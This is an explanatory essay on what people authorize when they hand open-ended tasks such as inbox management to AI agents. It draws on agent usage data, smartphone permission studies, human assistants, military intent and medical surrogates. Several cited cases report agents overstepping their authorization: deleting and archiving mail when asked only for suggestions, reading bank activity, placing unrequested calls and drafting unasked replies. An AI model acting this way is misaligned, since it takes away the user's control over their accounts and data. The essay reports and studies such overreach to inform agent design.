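# What users understand and intend when they delegate open-ended tasks to AI agents

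## What a person hands over with an open-ended task

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as sending mail, editing files or buying things. An agent with access to a crowded inbox can clear it, whereas a chatbot asked about the inbox gives advice. People now give agents open-ended tasks, which set a goal and leave the steps to the agent. An ordinary example is "Sort out my inbox." Siegler (2026), in *Blame My AI Agent*, describes leaving the daily management of an email account to three commercial agents: Meta's Muse, OpenAI's ChatGPT Dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet.

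An agent would be of little use if people had to list every step for it. But when someone lists no steps, the agent has to take many that the person has not obviously agreed to. Before the product ships, developers need to work out what the person has agreed to, because they have to decide when the agent should go ahead, when it should stop and ask, and what it should leave alone.

### From request to result

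To let Anthropic's Claude work on a Gmail account, the user picks Gmail from a directory, signs in to Google and grants the permissions on the screen, according to Anthropic's instructions. The user does this before giving the agent any task. The model can then call tools, which are small functions that each do one thing in another program. The tools Google offers to agents include ones for searching email, creating drafts and scheduling meetings.

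Once the agent has a goal, it works in a loop, and *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual cycle as thinking, acting and observing. The agent makes a plan, calls a tool, looks at the result, and then revises the plan or carries on. In an inbox, it might search for unread mail, group it by sender, archive one group and check what remains.

One of their worked examples shows how much an agent fills in. The prompt asked for a round trip between Boston and San Diego to attend the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, preferably on cheap, direct, late-night flights, but gave no dates. The agent looked up the conference dates and found few late flights. It then widened the travel dates on its own and found much cheaper overnight flights leaving a day earlier, at which point it stopped and presented its recommendations. A traveller might welcome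 the extra day in San Diego or might have a class to teach that afternoon. Since the agent had only recommended a flight, a wrong guess would have done very little harm.

Products differ a good deal in how often the user gets a say between the request and the report. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, a help page for an experimental feature, says that the agent may ask for more detail and shows a plan, and that the user taps Confirm or Decline for each task. Google also designed the agent to ask before sensitive actions such as sending messages or modifying data, and the user can stop it at any point. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a manual setting in which the agent pauses before each action and asks the user to allow or deny it. Anthropic also offers a setting called "Skip all approvals", which turns off these requests.

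Other products have given their agents more independence. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, reported that the agent in Comet, a web browser from the company Perplexity, ran on its own once a user had started it. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, lets the user choose between giving it full access to the machine and confining it to a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits what it can reach.

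When a task has fewer checkpoints, an agent can do more on the basis of a misreading before the user can correct it. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* that misreading a request leads a chatbot to give a poor answer, but can lead an agent to open files the user never meant to expose or permanently delete work.

### What people delegate

One of the largest counts of what people ask agents to do also comes from Comet. Yang and colleagues, most of them Perplexity employees, randomly sampled 100,000 people who had used the agent between July and October 2025 and had software classify all of their "agentic" requests. These were requests that led the agent to control the browser or act in an outside application such as an email client, not ordinary web searches.

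Productivity tasks such as editing documents and managing accounts made up 36% of requests, and learning and research made up 21%. Media, shopping, job hunting and travel accounted for most of the rest. Just over half of all requests were for personal purposes. Email management made up 5.7% of requests, but about 11% took the agent to an email service. Agents probably often enter an inbox for some other task.

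Within each subject, Yang and colleagues also counted the particular tasks in each request. One request can contain several, so the shares overlap.

| Subject of the request | Finding and summarizing | Changing something |
|---|---|---|
| Email | search 49%, summarize 23% | write or edit 33%, delete or unsubscribe 31%, send 10% |
| Flights and transport | search 93%, summarize 63% | book 10% |
| Lodging | search 93%, summarize 68% | book 6% |
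| Goods | search 72%, summarize 58% | add to cart 20%, purchase 5% or less |

For travel and shopping, these users mostly asked the agent to search and seldom asked it to spend their money. By contrast, nearly a third of email requests involved deleting messages or unsubscribing from senders, though only a tenth involved sending anything. These patterns may not show what people are willing to hand over, because agents were less capable in 2025 and some users may have known from experience that a booking would fail. The figures also cover only what users requested, not the steps the agent then took.

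The sample also left out enterprise customers and leaned towards early adopters. The typical respondent to a follow-up survey was a man of 35 or older who worked full-time in the technology industry. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) adds that research of this kind covers mostly US-based platforms, with little evidence from Chinese ones. Requests were also hard to classify. Two or three people labelled each of 1,000 requests by hand, and they disagreed about the main topic or subtopic of 370. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to uneven labelling, which is plausible. But the labellers only had to say what each request was about, while an agent has to work out what the request allows it to do.

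People can now use agents that work for longer stretches. In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) compared sessions that opened with near-identical requests to two Perplexity products. The agent, Computer, worked by itself for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for the search product. Computer's users also more often combined several interdependent subtasks in one request. A person who does this states the goal once and is present for fewer of the decisions.

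### Permission, authorization and intent

The person an agent acts for is called the principal, a term from the law of agency. If a principal types "Sort out my inbox," the instruction is only that sentence. Permission is what the software lets the agent do. Authorization is what the principal has agreed to have done on their behalf, in words or by clear implication. Intent is what the principal wants and would accept, whether or not they said it.

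Permission is the easiest of these to establish, and it is a poor guide to the others. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* reports that Claude can archive messages or move them to the trash but cannot permanently delete them. TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* reports that it can now also send mail. Anthropic made those choices, but Google influences them too. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports that in late November 2026 Google announced new controls on how AI assistants access Gmail. So what an agent can do in a mailbox depends on two companies as well as on the principal, who may have clicked through the sign-in months ago with another task in mind.

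Authorization is harder, because the four words specify so little. The agent has to read some mail, but it is unclear whether that includes the payslips and the letter from the clinic. Archiving seems close to what "sort out" means, but even a request to "archive unimportant emails", as in Google's own sample for Gemini Agent, leaves somebody to decide which emails are unimportant. Deleting old promotions might count as tidying. Replying to a colleague who has waited a week might count as sorting something out, but the agent would then be speaking for the principal. Unsubscribing from a shop's newsletter would stop the clutter, but perhaps also the discount codes. A narrower request removes some of this uncertainty. One example in the Comet study asks the agent to unsubscribe the user from promotional emails that arrive more than twice a month, which specifies an action, a kind of mail and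 a threshold. Most people who want their inbox sorted out are not that specific. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) regard this gap as unavoidable, because anyone who gives a high-level instruction also hands over discretion about the method.

That discretion has unstated limits, because there are actions the principal would not accept but did not explicitly rule out. For example, few people who ask an agent to tidy their inbox think to add that it should not answer their landlord.

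An agent overreaches when it acts outside its authorization, even if it does no harm. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) open *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* with an example in which Emily asks her agent to look through her work mail and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent returns its list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of messages. The deleted messages turn out to be promotions, and she has lost nothing she needed. Zhang and colleagues still count the case as a failure, solely because the agent had permission for every step but lacked authorization, since Emily had asked for suggestions. An agent can also overreach by reading information. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) includes the example of an agent that reads the principal's bank activity to help with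 a trip budget, as well as one that telephones an airport when nobody requested a call.

A user can also authorize an action they don't want. The instruction "delete all the newsletters" authorizes an agent to delete every newsletter, including the one that contains Friday's concert tickets, even though the user wants to keep the tickets.

### How anyone could know what the principal intended

Researchers and agents both have to infer a principal's intent from what the principal says beforehand, what they approve during the work and how they react afterwards. Much of that intent concerns steps the principal has never considered, so it consists of how they would respond if those steps came up.

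It is easy to ask people beforehand what they would let an agent do, but the question is hypothetical. When Anthropic announced that Claude could send Gmail messages, it added that users would control when the agent needed their approval. TechRadar still reported many worried replies from people who disliked the idea of email being sent without their seeing it. They were imagining these emails, because no agent had yet written one for them. After two weeks of routine, accurate replies, some would surely still object but others might not, and their comments don't show who would change their minds. A survey also covers only the steps its designers thought of.

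An approval during the work is better in one respect, because it concerns a real message and a real action. But a tap on "Allow" shows agreement only if the person read the prompt, and the same is true of permission prompts in coding agents. Gemini Agent has a "Confirm all" button beside the individual ones, and a user who taps it may have considered every item in the plan or none of them. A user who has turned approvals off leaves no evidence of this kind.

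People who react afterwards can see what the agent did, but they also know how it turned out, which affects their judgment. If an agent deletes two hundred promotions, the person may be grateful when nothing is missing but furious about the same decision when one of them held a refund voucher. Still, Mittal and colleagues cite evidence that users often regret an agent's overstepping even when they rate the final result a success. Later reactions also depend on memory, and in Mittal and colleagues' own study of 73 experienced users, unprompted recollections proved an unreliable measure of how often agents had failed. This is less of a problem for studies such as *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), which gathered reactions to a real agent straight after use.

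A principal may have no settled view about a step until they encounter it, and the view may keep changing afterwards, so there may be no intent for the three kinds of evidence to reveal. Siegler's account of living with email agents seems to be an example. Siegler let the agents sort the mail and flag what needed an answer, but when they began drafting replies unasked, Siegler rejected every draft. Siegler wanted to know what the agents were telling people in Siegler's name, even though the drafts were not bad, and described the refusal as holding for now. At first Siegler also kept checking the inbox by hand, but felt comfortable stopping a few months later. Meanwhile, Muse had started, without explicit instruction, to list which messages Siegler was still waiting on, and Siegler welcomed this.

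This case involves one technology writer testing three products at once, so it proves nothing about people in general, but it does raise a difficulty for anyone who wants to design around intent. Siegler may always have objected to ghostwritten email, and a good question on the first day would then have revealed the objection. Or the objection may have formed only when the first draft appeared, so that no earlier question could have revealed it. To tell which, a researcher would need to ask the same person before the first draft, when it appears and again some months later.

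## Phone permission dialogs: what people understood when they tapped "allow"

Smartphone users faced a simpler version of this problem well before AI agents arrived. An app needs a person's permission to access information such as their location or text messages. Researchers have watched people decide whether to grant these permissions, asked for their reasons immediately afterwards, and questioned them again weeks later, mostly on Android phones. Their results are the best-measured precedent for what a tap on "Allow" means in response to an agent's request.

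### The list before installation

Before version 6.0, Android listed all the permissions an app wanted on the last page before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether people read and understood these lists. Two of their figures became well known. They reported that 17% of users paid attention to the permissions and 3% understood them, though the second figure is easy to misread.

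The attention figure comes from two studies. Felt and colleagues asked 308 Android users, recruited through in-app advertisements, what they had looked at before their last download, and 17.5% ticked permissions from a list of options. Because people tend to exaggerate their caution in surveys, the researchers also had 25 users in a coffee shop install a coupon app on their own phones while describing what they were doing. The interviewers did not mention permissions unless the participant did. Of the 24 people whose installation counted, four looked at the permission list, ten ignored it but knew it existed, and ten did not know it was there. Four out of 24 is also 17%, but with so few people the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 37%.

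The survey showed each person three permission labels and asked what each would let an app do. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones. Eight of 302 people (2.6%) got all three right, and the average score was 21%. Many people without a perfect score still understood something, since 53% of all answers included at least one correct option. For example, one question required people to tick both "sent" and "received" text messages. About half of the 54 people who saw it chose each option, but none got the question fully right.

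Chamseddine and Candea (2012) soon misreported these figures in *Making Smartphone Application Permissions Meaningful for the Average User*, writing that 17% of users knew about the list and that only 3% of those had some understanding of it. In fact, 14 of the 24 people in the laboratory study knew about the list, and the 3% is a share of everyone who took the quiz.

Another part of the laboratory study is more worrying than the quiz. Participants opened the permissions of an app they had recently used, explained them, and then said whether the app could send text messages without their knowledge. Only nine of 25 were right, which is no better than guessing. Some reasoned that an app with network access must be able to send texts. Android required a separate permission for texting, but people could rule out texting only if they knew that permission existed, and Android had 134 permissions.

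People's accounts of their own vigilance are also a poor guide to their behavior. In *Bayesian Evaluation of User App Choices in the Presence of Risk Communication* (Momenzadeh, Gopavaram and colleagues, 2020), 60 people chose apps from a working imitation of Google's app store. Afterwards, 79.6% said they had at some point refused an app because of its permissions, but this happened only once during the experiment. The participants were using the researchers' tablets and had little of their own at risk, which may explain part of the gap.

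### What the apps did afterwards

Even a careful reader could not tell from the permission list when or how often an app would use a permission. In *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues modified Android to log each use and had 36 people use the modified phones as their main phones for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests, more than 100,000 per person per day. Many were routine checks, such as whether the phone had a connection. But apps also obtained sensitive data, mostly location, about 5,100 times per person per day. Apps made three quarters of all requests when the person had no sign that they were running.

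The phones also took occasional screenshots when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions. At the end of the week, participants looked at their screenshots, learned what the app had accessed and said whether they would have prevented it. They would have blocked 149 of 423 requests, or 35%. Thirty of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one (83%, although the paper prints 80%). These rates are probably higher than real refusal rates would have been, because the question was hypothetical and a refusal could not break the app.

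The most common objection, given in 79 of the 149 refusals, was that the app did not need the data for what it was doing. In 49 cases the participant considered the data private. Participants would have allowed 274 requests, 195 of them because they thought the request was necessary for the app to work.

### Contextual integrity

Wijesekera and colleagues interpreted these answers using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). According to the theory, a flow of information is acceptable if it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on what the information is, whom it concerns, who sends it, who receives it and the terms on which it is sent. For example, a doctor may send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

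Similarly, one participant in the phone study accepted a weather app's use of their location because a forecast depends on it. Another objected, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am." A general rule to allow or deny location access would have gone against what one of them wanted.

Participants also objected more often to requests from apps they couldn't see. They would have blocked 43% of requests from apps running out of sight, compared with 29% from apps that were visible or otherwise noticeable. When the survey happened to ask someone twice about the same app and permission, the two answers matched only 51% of the time, but they matched 84% of the time when the app's visibility was also the same. For requests made while the screen was on, the best statistical model of the answers used the person, the app and its visibility, and adding the type of permission made it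 slightly worse.

That is decent evidence that the setting explained people's answers better than the type of data did. The type still had some influence, since including it improved the model by one measure when the screen was off, and a third of the refusals were about sensitive data. Individuals also differed a great deal. A model that used only the person's identity fitted far better than one that used only the app, which helps explain why researchers have built software to learn each user's answers.

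Wijesekera and colleagues also simplified the theory by treating anything that defied the user's expectations as a violation. But expectations can differ from norms, since someone may fully expect a free game to track them and still think it shouldn't.

### Asking at the moment of use

Android 6.0 replaced the install-time permission list with prompts that appear when an app first needs a resource. The timing can make the reason for a request clear, which the list could not do. A person who has just pressed the microphone button knows why the app needs the microphone.

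Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, followed 157 people in the United States for six weeks on their own phones. A short survey appeared right after many of their decisions. Participants allowed 84% of requests, though about half of them refused at least one. They could give several reasons for each decision, including these:

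| Reason for allowing | Share of approvals | Reason for denying | Share of denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted a feature that needs it | 68% | App shouldn't need it | 41% |
| Trusted the developer | 32% | App should work without it | 40% |
| Thought the app wouldn't work otherwise | 24% | Could always allow it later | 40% |
| Had nothing to hide | 18% | Considered it very sensitive | 21% |
| Wanted the screen to go away | 10% | Wanted the screen to go away | 13% |

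In about two thirds of approvals, the person had a particular feature in mind, which is much closer to authorization than accepting a list of permissions without reading it. But some people agreed grudgingly. After 10% of approvals, participants disagreed with the statement that they didn't mind giving the app access. Someone might, for example, share their contacts only because a messaging app seems useless without them.

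The study's participants were probably more permissive than most people, since all of them had agreed to install an app that monitored their phone use. Three of its four authors worked at Google, which makes Android. Still, a much larger study supports its finding on expectations. Cao, Xia and colleagues followed 1,719 people across 10 countries and regions for 30 days and found that users were more than twice as likely to deny a request they had not expected.

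Bonné and colleagues also came close to the repeated questioning that a case like Siegler's calls for. At the end of the six weeks, they asked participants how comfortable they would be with particular apps having particular data, without mentioning that the apps already had permission to get it. Participants answered "not at all comfortable" in 29% of cases, whereas they had minded 10% of their approvals when they gave them.

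The two questions were different, so the change in answers isn't clear evidence of regret. The later one covered apps that people had installed before the study began, and it named specific data, such as photos, where the original prompt had referred to "storage". Some participants may have held the same view throughout but not understood what they had allowed until the later question.

*Stuck in the Permissions With You* (Tahaei, Abu-Salma and Rashid, 2023) surveyed 309 British phone users and found that 57.9% had never withdrawn a permission. Some saw no reason to, while others didn't know how or hadn't thought of it.

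### Habituation

Asking more often gives people more chances to object, but people also pay less attention to a prompt the more often they see it, which is called habituation. Felt and colleagues had already found signs of this. Of the ten people who knew about the permission list but ignored it, three said they used to read it.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect over three weeks. Every weekday, 102 students each chose three apps from an online store that the researchers had secretly built, installed them on their own phones and ranked them. The researchers told them never to install an app that asked for any of four permissions, such as recording audio at any time or charging purchases to a credit card. The students had to pass a quiz on these permissions before starting, so a student who later accepted one probably knew it was forbidden.

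At the start, the students refused 87% of the forbidden requests. By the end, after about 70 warnings each, students who always saw the same warning design refused 55%, while those who saw the design keep changing refused 76%.

Habituation may not explain the whole fall from 87% to 55%. The students also had a daily quota to meet, and they may have noticed that nothing bad ever happened. But both groups had the same quota and the same uneventful experience, and students were randomly assigned to a design, so the gap of 21 percentage points is hard to explain without a difference in attention. Even in the first group, the wording of the warnings differed from app to app because each listed different permissions, so new text in a familiar box was not enough to keep people reading.

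### From apps to agents

An app asks for a fixed resource, such as the microphone, and its developer has largely decided in advance what the app will do with it. An agent chooses its actions as it goes, so no sign-in screen can list them. The main lesson of the install-time studies, that accepting a broad permission is very weak evidence of what a person has authorized, should therefore apply even more strongly to agents. Users will probably also struggle to work out what an agent cannot do, as they did with text-message permissions.

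The 3% figure came from labels such as "Read phone state and identity", which are much harder to understand than a prompt that displays a draft email and its recipient. But some agent prompts are no clearer than Android's labels. For example, a coding agent may ask to run a line of code that its user cannot read.

People's preference for relevant requests should carry over to agents too. Relevance is easier to judge for an agent, because the principal has named a goal, whereas phone users had to guess what an app was for. If the goal is a tidy inbox, searching old mail makes sense, but opening the photo library is irrelevant, which is a good reason not to do it. But relevance worked well as a test on phones partly because most apps have a narrow job. A broad goal can make almost anything relevant. Replying to every message, for example, would be one way to clear an inbox. Relevance therefore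 does not amount to authorization. The agent that read its principal's bank activity to help with a trip budget had found relevant information and still overreached.

Contextual integrity applies more narrowly to agents because it is a theory about where information goes. It can help decide whether an agent may quote a letter from the clinic in a message to a colleague. It is much less useful for deciding whether the agent may delete the letter, since deleting it discloses nothing.

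Phone users' dislike of apps acting out of sight may not carry over to agents at all. People give an agent a task partly so they can stop watching, and they expect it to carry on without them. But then nobody is there to answer a prompt. Someone who returns to ten queued requests has lost much of the context that made prompts at the moment of use better than an upfront list.

It looks risky for agents to reuse a person's saved permission answers. If people gave the same answer about the same app and permission only half the time, then tapping "always allow" for a routine email is weak evidence that they would allow the next one. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* examined whether a person's clicks could serve as evidence of authorization, and found that people who had seen an app use a resource in response to a click did not come to expect the app to use it later in the background.

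Habituation is the finding most likely to apply to agents, although it may set in at a different speed. Agents' prompts tend to show new text in a familiar box, like the warnings in the student experiment whose design stayed the same. High approval rates for coding agents could therefore mean that users have stopped reading or that the agent mostly proposes sensible things. Vance and colleagues could separate inattention from agreement because they planted requests that every participant already knew to refuse.

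## Delegating to people: assistants, subordinates and medical surrogates

People have long given each other goals and left the steps open, which they could not do with early phone apps. An executive asks an assistant to deal with the day's mail, an officer gives a subordinate an objective, and a patient names a relative to choose treatments if the patient no longer can. The delegate has to guess what the principal left unsaid. Researchers have measured how often such guesses were right in a few of these relationships.

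Milewski and Lewis (1997), in *Delegating to software agents*, argued that software designers should study human delegation. Instead of doing the task with a tool, the user of an agent entrusts the task to it, then monitors and judges its performance. Milewski and Lewis warned that people find delegation difficult and often avoid it, and they pointed designers to research on management and organizations. Secretaries are the most obvious example of people who do delegated work, but Erickson, Danis and colleagues (2008) remarked more than a decade later that researchers had paid them almost no attention. Their paper, *Assistance*, studied administrative assistants and the people they worked for.

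### How assistants learn what is wanted

Some human assistants do the job that people now give to email agents. For *Working Together Inside an Emailbox*, Muller and Gruen (2005) interviewed 16 assistants to senior managers at a large technology company. All 16 had access to their manager's main email account, and half said the manager received more than 100 messages on a typical day.

These assistants did a lot without asking first. Four of them edited incoming messages to add notes for the manager. Muller and Gruen give the example of a wordy invitation to speak, which an assistant might shorten to a note that the talk falls in the week of the manager's Denver trip, followed by "I've told them no." An assistant who writes this has to be fairly sure that the manager would put the trip first. The manager also learns from the note what happened, probably while there is still time to reverse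 the decision.

The assistants and managers checked in with each other often. Nine assistants said that they and their managers copied each other on the mail they sent. Five had a scheduled "mail session" with the manager every day, by phone if the manager was travelling. In *A Collaborative Assistant for Email* (1999), Gruen, Sidner and colleagues observed sessions of this kind. The assistant brought printouts of the mail, and the manager went through them page by page, asking questions, dictating replies, and changing or approving letters the assistant had drafted. Assistants probably learn most of their managers' unstated limits by watching them make many small decisions every day and hearing when a draft is wrong, though neither study measured this.

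Four assistants also said they hardly ever deleted anything except obvious junk, even though they had the access to do so and knew their managers well. Keeping an unnecessary message does almost no harm, but a deleted one may be impossible to replace. Their habit seems a sensible default for an agent whose principal has not mentioned deletion.

Muller and Gruen found their interviewees through a council of senior assistants at one company, so the interviewees were probably unusually capable. The researchers also heard only the assistants' side, and a manager may have resented some decisions that the assistant thought were welcome.

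In *Administrative Assistants as Interruption Mediators*, Dabbish and Baker (2003) asked six assistants at one university, all known for being good at the job or dedicated to it, how they decided whether to let a caller or visitor interrupt the person they supported. Dabbish and Baker turned the answers into a model of 37 if-then rules. In the model, the assistant judges how important the caller is to the person being supported, asks callers of ordinary importance what they want, and weighs this against what the person is doing. A do-not-disturb sign keeps out everyone except the most important callers, such as family members or the university's president.

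Most of these rules would work in any office, but an assistant has to learn on the job who matters to the person they support. An agent that followed all 37 rules from its first day could still turn away a co-author its principal had been trying to reach all week. Dabbish and Baker had not yet compared the model with the assistants' real decisions, or with what the people they supported would have preferred, so their work describes a method but does not show how well it works.

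People also fit their instructions to what they think the delegate will understand. Gruen and colleagues had people work through their email while speaking to a researcher who shared control of the software. The more people were asked to pretend that this helper was a computer, the more they stuck to low-level commands. They talked about their goals much more when told to treat the helper as a human who understood email and calendars. The study took place in the 1990s. People now give software goals without being told to treat it as a human, and when they do, they may be assuming that it understands the limits a human assistant would.

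### Strangers in the inbox

A new agent is more like a temp who has never met the principal than a long-serving secretary. Kokkalis, Köhn and colleagues (2013) studied this kind of delegate in *EmailValet*. They hired three assistants through an online marketplace to work for a week in the inboxes of 28 university students. The assistants read the mail and turned it into to-do items, such as "Print out flight information", which the student could accept or decline. The assistants could not delete anything and, by default, saw only the 100 most recent messages. Students could also block particular kinds of mail.

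Students accepted 71.6% of the items overall, but the share rose from 62.1% on the first day to 84.8% on the last. The assistants could see which items a student had declined, sometimes with a comment explaining why. They could also ask questions in a chat window. After one student declined an item, the assistant asked whether to keep making tasks from that sender's mail, and the student said yes. Without asking, the assistant might have stopped making tasks from that sender's mail because of one declined item.

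Kokkalis and colleagues attribute the rise to this feedback and to the assistants' growing knowledge of the students. They are probably right, but every student's assistant received some feedback, so there was no group without feedback to compare against. The students may also have become less choosy. One admitted to accepting tasks they would never have bothered to write down themselves.

The assistants also missed some tasks. On days when students could see the assistants' work, the assistants found 68.6% of the tasks students turned out to want, although some of the rest were in mail the assistants had not yet reached. Students mostly blamed missing context, since often only someone who knows a person's life can tell that a task is important. The assistants recognized the problem and asked for a short fact file on each person, including their job and where they lived.

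The study also provides a rare comparison between what people say about delegating their email and what they do. Before the trial, Kokkalis and colleagues asked 585 Americans on a website for paid online tasks how much of their inbox they would share with a remote assistant. Of these, 38.1% said they would share nothing, 35.4% would share only a few messages picked by hand, and 4.1% would share everything. In the trial, only two of the 28 students picked messages by hand, and most either shared everything or set up filters.

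The two groups were very different, because the students had volunteered for a study that involved showing their mail to a stranger. The changes in the students' attitudes are more telling. Eighteen of the 28 felt somewhat uncomfortable at first, ten of those became more comfortable during the week, and nobody became less comfortable. A small, restricted job gave one student a reason to widen the authorization herself. She hid her boyfriend's emails at first, then shared them when she realized that he was sending her things to do.

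Another student was less enthusiastic. She found it weird that the assistant was reading family emails but didn't feel strongly enough to change the settings, and "just kind of went with it." An agent developer looking only at the settings could not tell her from someone who was happy with the arrangement.

### Officers who had the goal in writing

Email users rarely explain what they are trying to achieve, which makes it hard to tell whether a wrong guess is the delegate's fault. American army commanders, by contrast, issue their orders with a statement of intent, which explains the purpose of an operation so that subordinates can still act sensibly when the plan no longer fits the situation.

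Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, tested how well commanders communicate their intent to subordinates. Four battalion commanders and their staffs wrote orders for a simulated operation. Each battalion had four company commanders, who used the battalion's orders to write their own and briefed them back to the battalion commander. An investigator read all the orders and devised two surprises for each battalion. In one, a company could not carry out its mission as planned but could still serve the battalion commander's larger objective. In the other, the company succeeded unexpectedly well and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander's statement of intent contained enough information to deal with both.

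The battalion commanders first said how they would expect the companies to respond. The company commanders then reasoned aloud on video about what they would do, and the battalion commanders watched the recordings and judged whether each decision matched their intent. With 16 company commanders and two surprises each, there were 32 decisions:

| Battalion commander's verdict | What the researchers found | Decisions |
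|---|---|---|
| Did not match | | 15 |
| Matched | A genuine match | 11 |
| Matched | A match by coincidence, because the company commander had misread the situation | 3 |
| Matched | A substantially different decision, but "along the right lines" | 3 |

Shattuck and Woods therefore report two success rates. The battalion commanders approved 53% of the decisions, but only 34% were genuine matches. The lower figure is the better guide to whether the subordinates had understood, but it is too strict as a measure of what a principal would accept. A decision that a commander watched and was content with fell within the commander's intent, even if the commander would have chosen something else. On that view, the three decisions "along the right lines" count as successes.

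In the three coincidences, by contrast, the company commanders stayed where they were, as their superiors wanted, but only because they had misunderstood their information. They might well have got the next decision wrong. An agent can also do what its principal wants by accident. If it leaves a confidential letter unread because it failed to open the file, the principal will see the same result as if it had respected their privacy.

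The officers who got it right began by working out where the friendly and enemy forces were, and they referred to their orders and the statement of intent. Those who got it wrong generally did not mention the statement. Some stuck to their assigned mission even when a major event nearby threatened the objective the mission was meant to serve. A few would not act until they had more information. Others made plain mistakes, such as ordering a move there was no time to make. So telling subordinates to show more initiative, or less, would have fixed only some of the errors.

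The company commanders had worked for their superiors for between one week and 21 months, and those who had served longer did not visibly do better. But the study included only 16 commanders, so it could have missed quite a large difference.

The success rates are rough for the same reason, and they come from decisions the investigator designed to be hard, so they don't show that army officers misjudge their commanders half the time in ordinary work. But unexpected situations are when a statement of intent matters, because a subordinate can simply follow the plan as long as it works.

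### Relatives who choose medical treatment

When a patient can no longer make decisions, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, who may be someone the patient chose or the next of kin. The standard instruction, called substituted judgment, is to choose what the patient would have chosen. Researchers can test how well surrogates predict this by asking patients who can still decide what they would choose in a hypothetical illness, asking their surrogates to predict the answer, and comparing the two.

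Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, gathered every study of this kind that they could find. The 16 studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, who together gave 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates predicted the patient's wishes correctly 68% of the time.

How good 68% accuracy is depends on how varied the patients' wishes were. Guessing at random between "treat" and "don't treat" would be right half the time. But if 70% of patients wanted a given treatment, always guessing "treat" would be right 70% of the time, without any knowledge of the individual patient. So we can't tell from the 68% figure how much the surrogates' personal knowledge helped. They were still wrong in about a third of cases, on questions that were very important to the patient.

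Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than others. More surprisingly, neither did surrogates who had already discussed treatment with the patient, possibly because such conversations often don't cover the decision that eventually comes up. In a study of kidney patients and their relatives reported by Medical Xpress (2021), most relatives had discussed treatment preferences with the patient, but fewer than a third had discussed whether the patient would want hospice care, or would want to stop dialysis if they got sicker. These relatives were probably better informed than most, since many patients refused to name anyone for the researchers to contact, and the relatives who took part tended to be closely involved in the patient's care.

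Writing everything down in advance doesn't solve this either, because even the most detailed advance directive, a document recording a patient's wishes for future treatment, cannot give clear instructions for every situation (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*).

The review undermines the idea that a close relationship, or a general talk about values, is enough to make someone a reliable judge of a particular choice. It does not show that knowing someone is useless, because the surrogates in these studies were mostly close to the patient already, and a stranger might have done worse.

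The hired email assistants did improve within a week. Their percentages are not comparable with the surrogates', because picking out a to-do item is very different from choosing a treatment. But the assistants made the same kind of decision repeatedly and learned each time whether they had been right, whereas a surrogate may face the decision only once, with a patient who can no longer correct them. This suggests that a delegate learns more from correction on the same kind of decision than from general familiarity with the person. If so, an agent could become good at archiving its principal's newsletters in a few days and still be a poor judge of whether to answer the landlord.

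There is good evidence that close human delegates often guess wrong, but it comes from rare and difficult decisions. These studies didn't measure how often an experienced secretary misjudges what to do with an ordinary email. That may hardly ever happen, given how often secretaries and managers talk.

### How much discretion people want to give

A wrong prediction matters less if the principal never wanted the delegate to follow their preferences exactly, and many people don't want that. *How Important Is 'Accuracy' of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?* (2013) examined how much leeway people would give a surrogate to decide whether to enrol them in medical research if they lost the ability to decide, including leeway to go against their stated wishes. Some participants attended a session where they learned about and discussed the issue. A month later, 71% of this group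 would give their surrogate leeway even over a risky gene-transfer experiment.

The other 29% were unwilling to be overruled on the same decision. A single policy for everyone would either override people who meant exactly what they said or restrict surrogates whom the others trusted to overrule them.

People's willingness to give leeway also depended on the situation and on how much they had thought about it, so an answer given once on a form may not last. The group that had attended the session was more willing than the comparison group. For a study involving a lumbar puncture, the difference appeared immediately and was still there a month later, but for a vaccine study it had faded by then.

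Some advance directives now address this by stating how strictly to follow them. *Flaws in advance directives that request withdrawing assisted feeding in late-stage dementia* (2022) places the Dartmouth Dementia Directive at one extreme because it describes itself as guidance that does not limit the surrogate's authority. Dutch law lets doctors depart from a directive for well-founded reasons, while British doctors who disregard one could be liable for battery unless the patient did not anticipate the circumstances or has acted in a way that clearly contradicts the directive.

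The same paper illustrates why people might want to allow some leeway in how their directives are followed. A patient may have signed a directive asking doctors to stop life-sustaining treatment once the patient can no longer recognize their own children. The patient reaches that point but still seems serene, and smiles. The directive's condition has been met, but it is no longer obvious that the patient would want treatment stopped. Some people would want the doctors to stop it anyway, having written the directive precisely so that nobody would hesitate, while others would be horrified if the doctors did so.

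People also disagree about what they want from an email assistant, though the stakes are much lower. Some students in the EmailValet trial complained that their assistants were overeager and made tasks out of irrelevant mailing lists. Another student called the assistant "too conservative" and wanted more.

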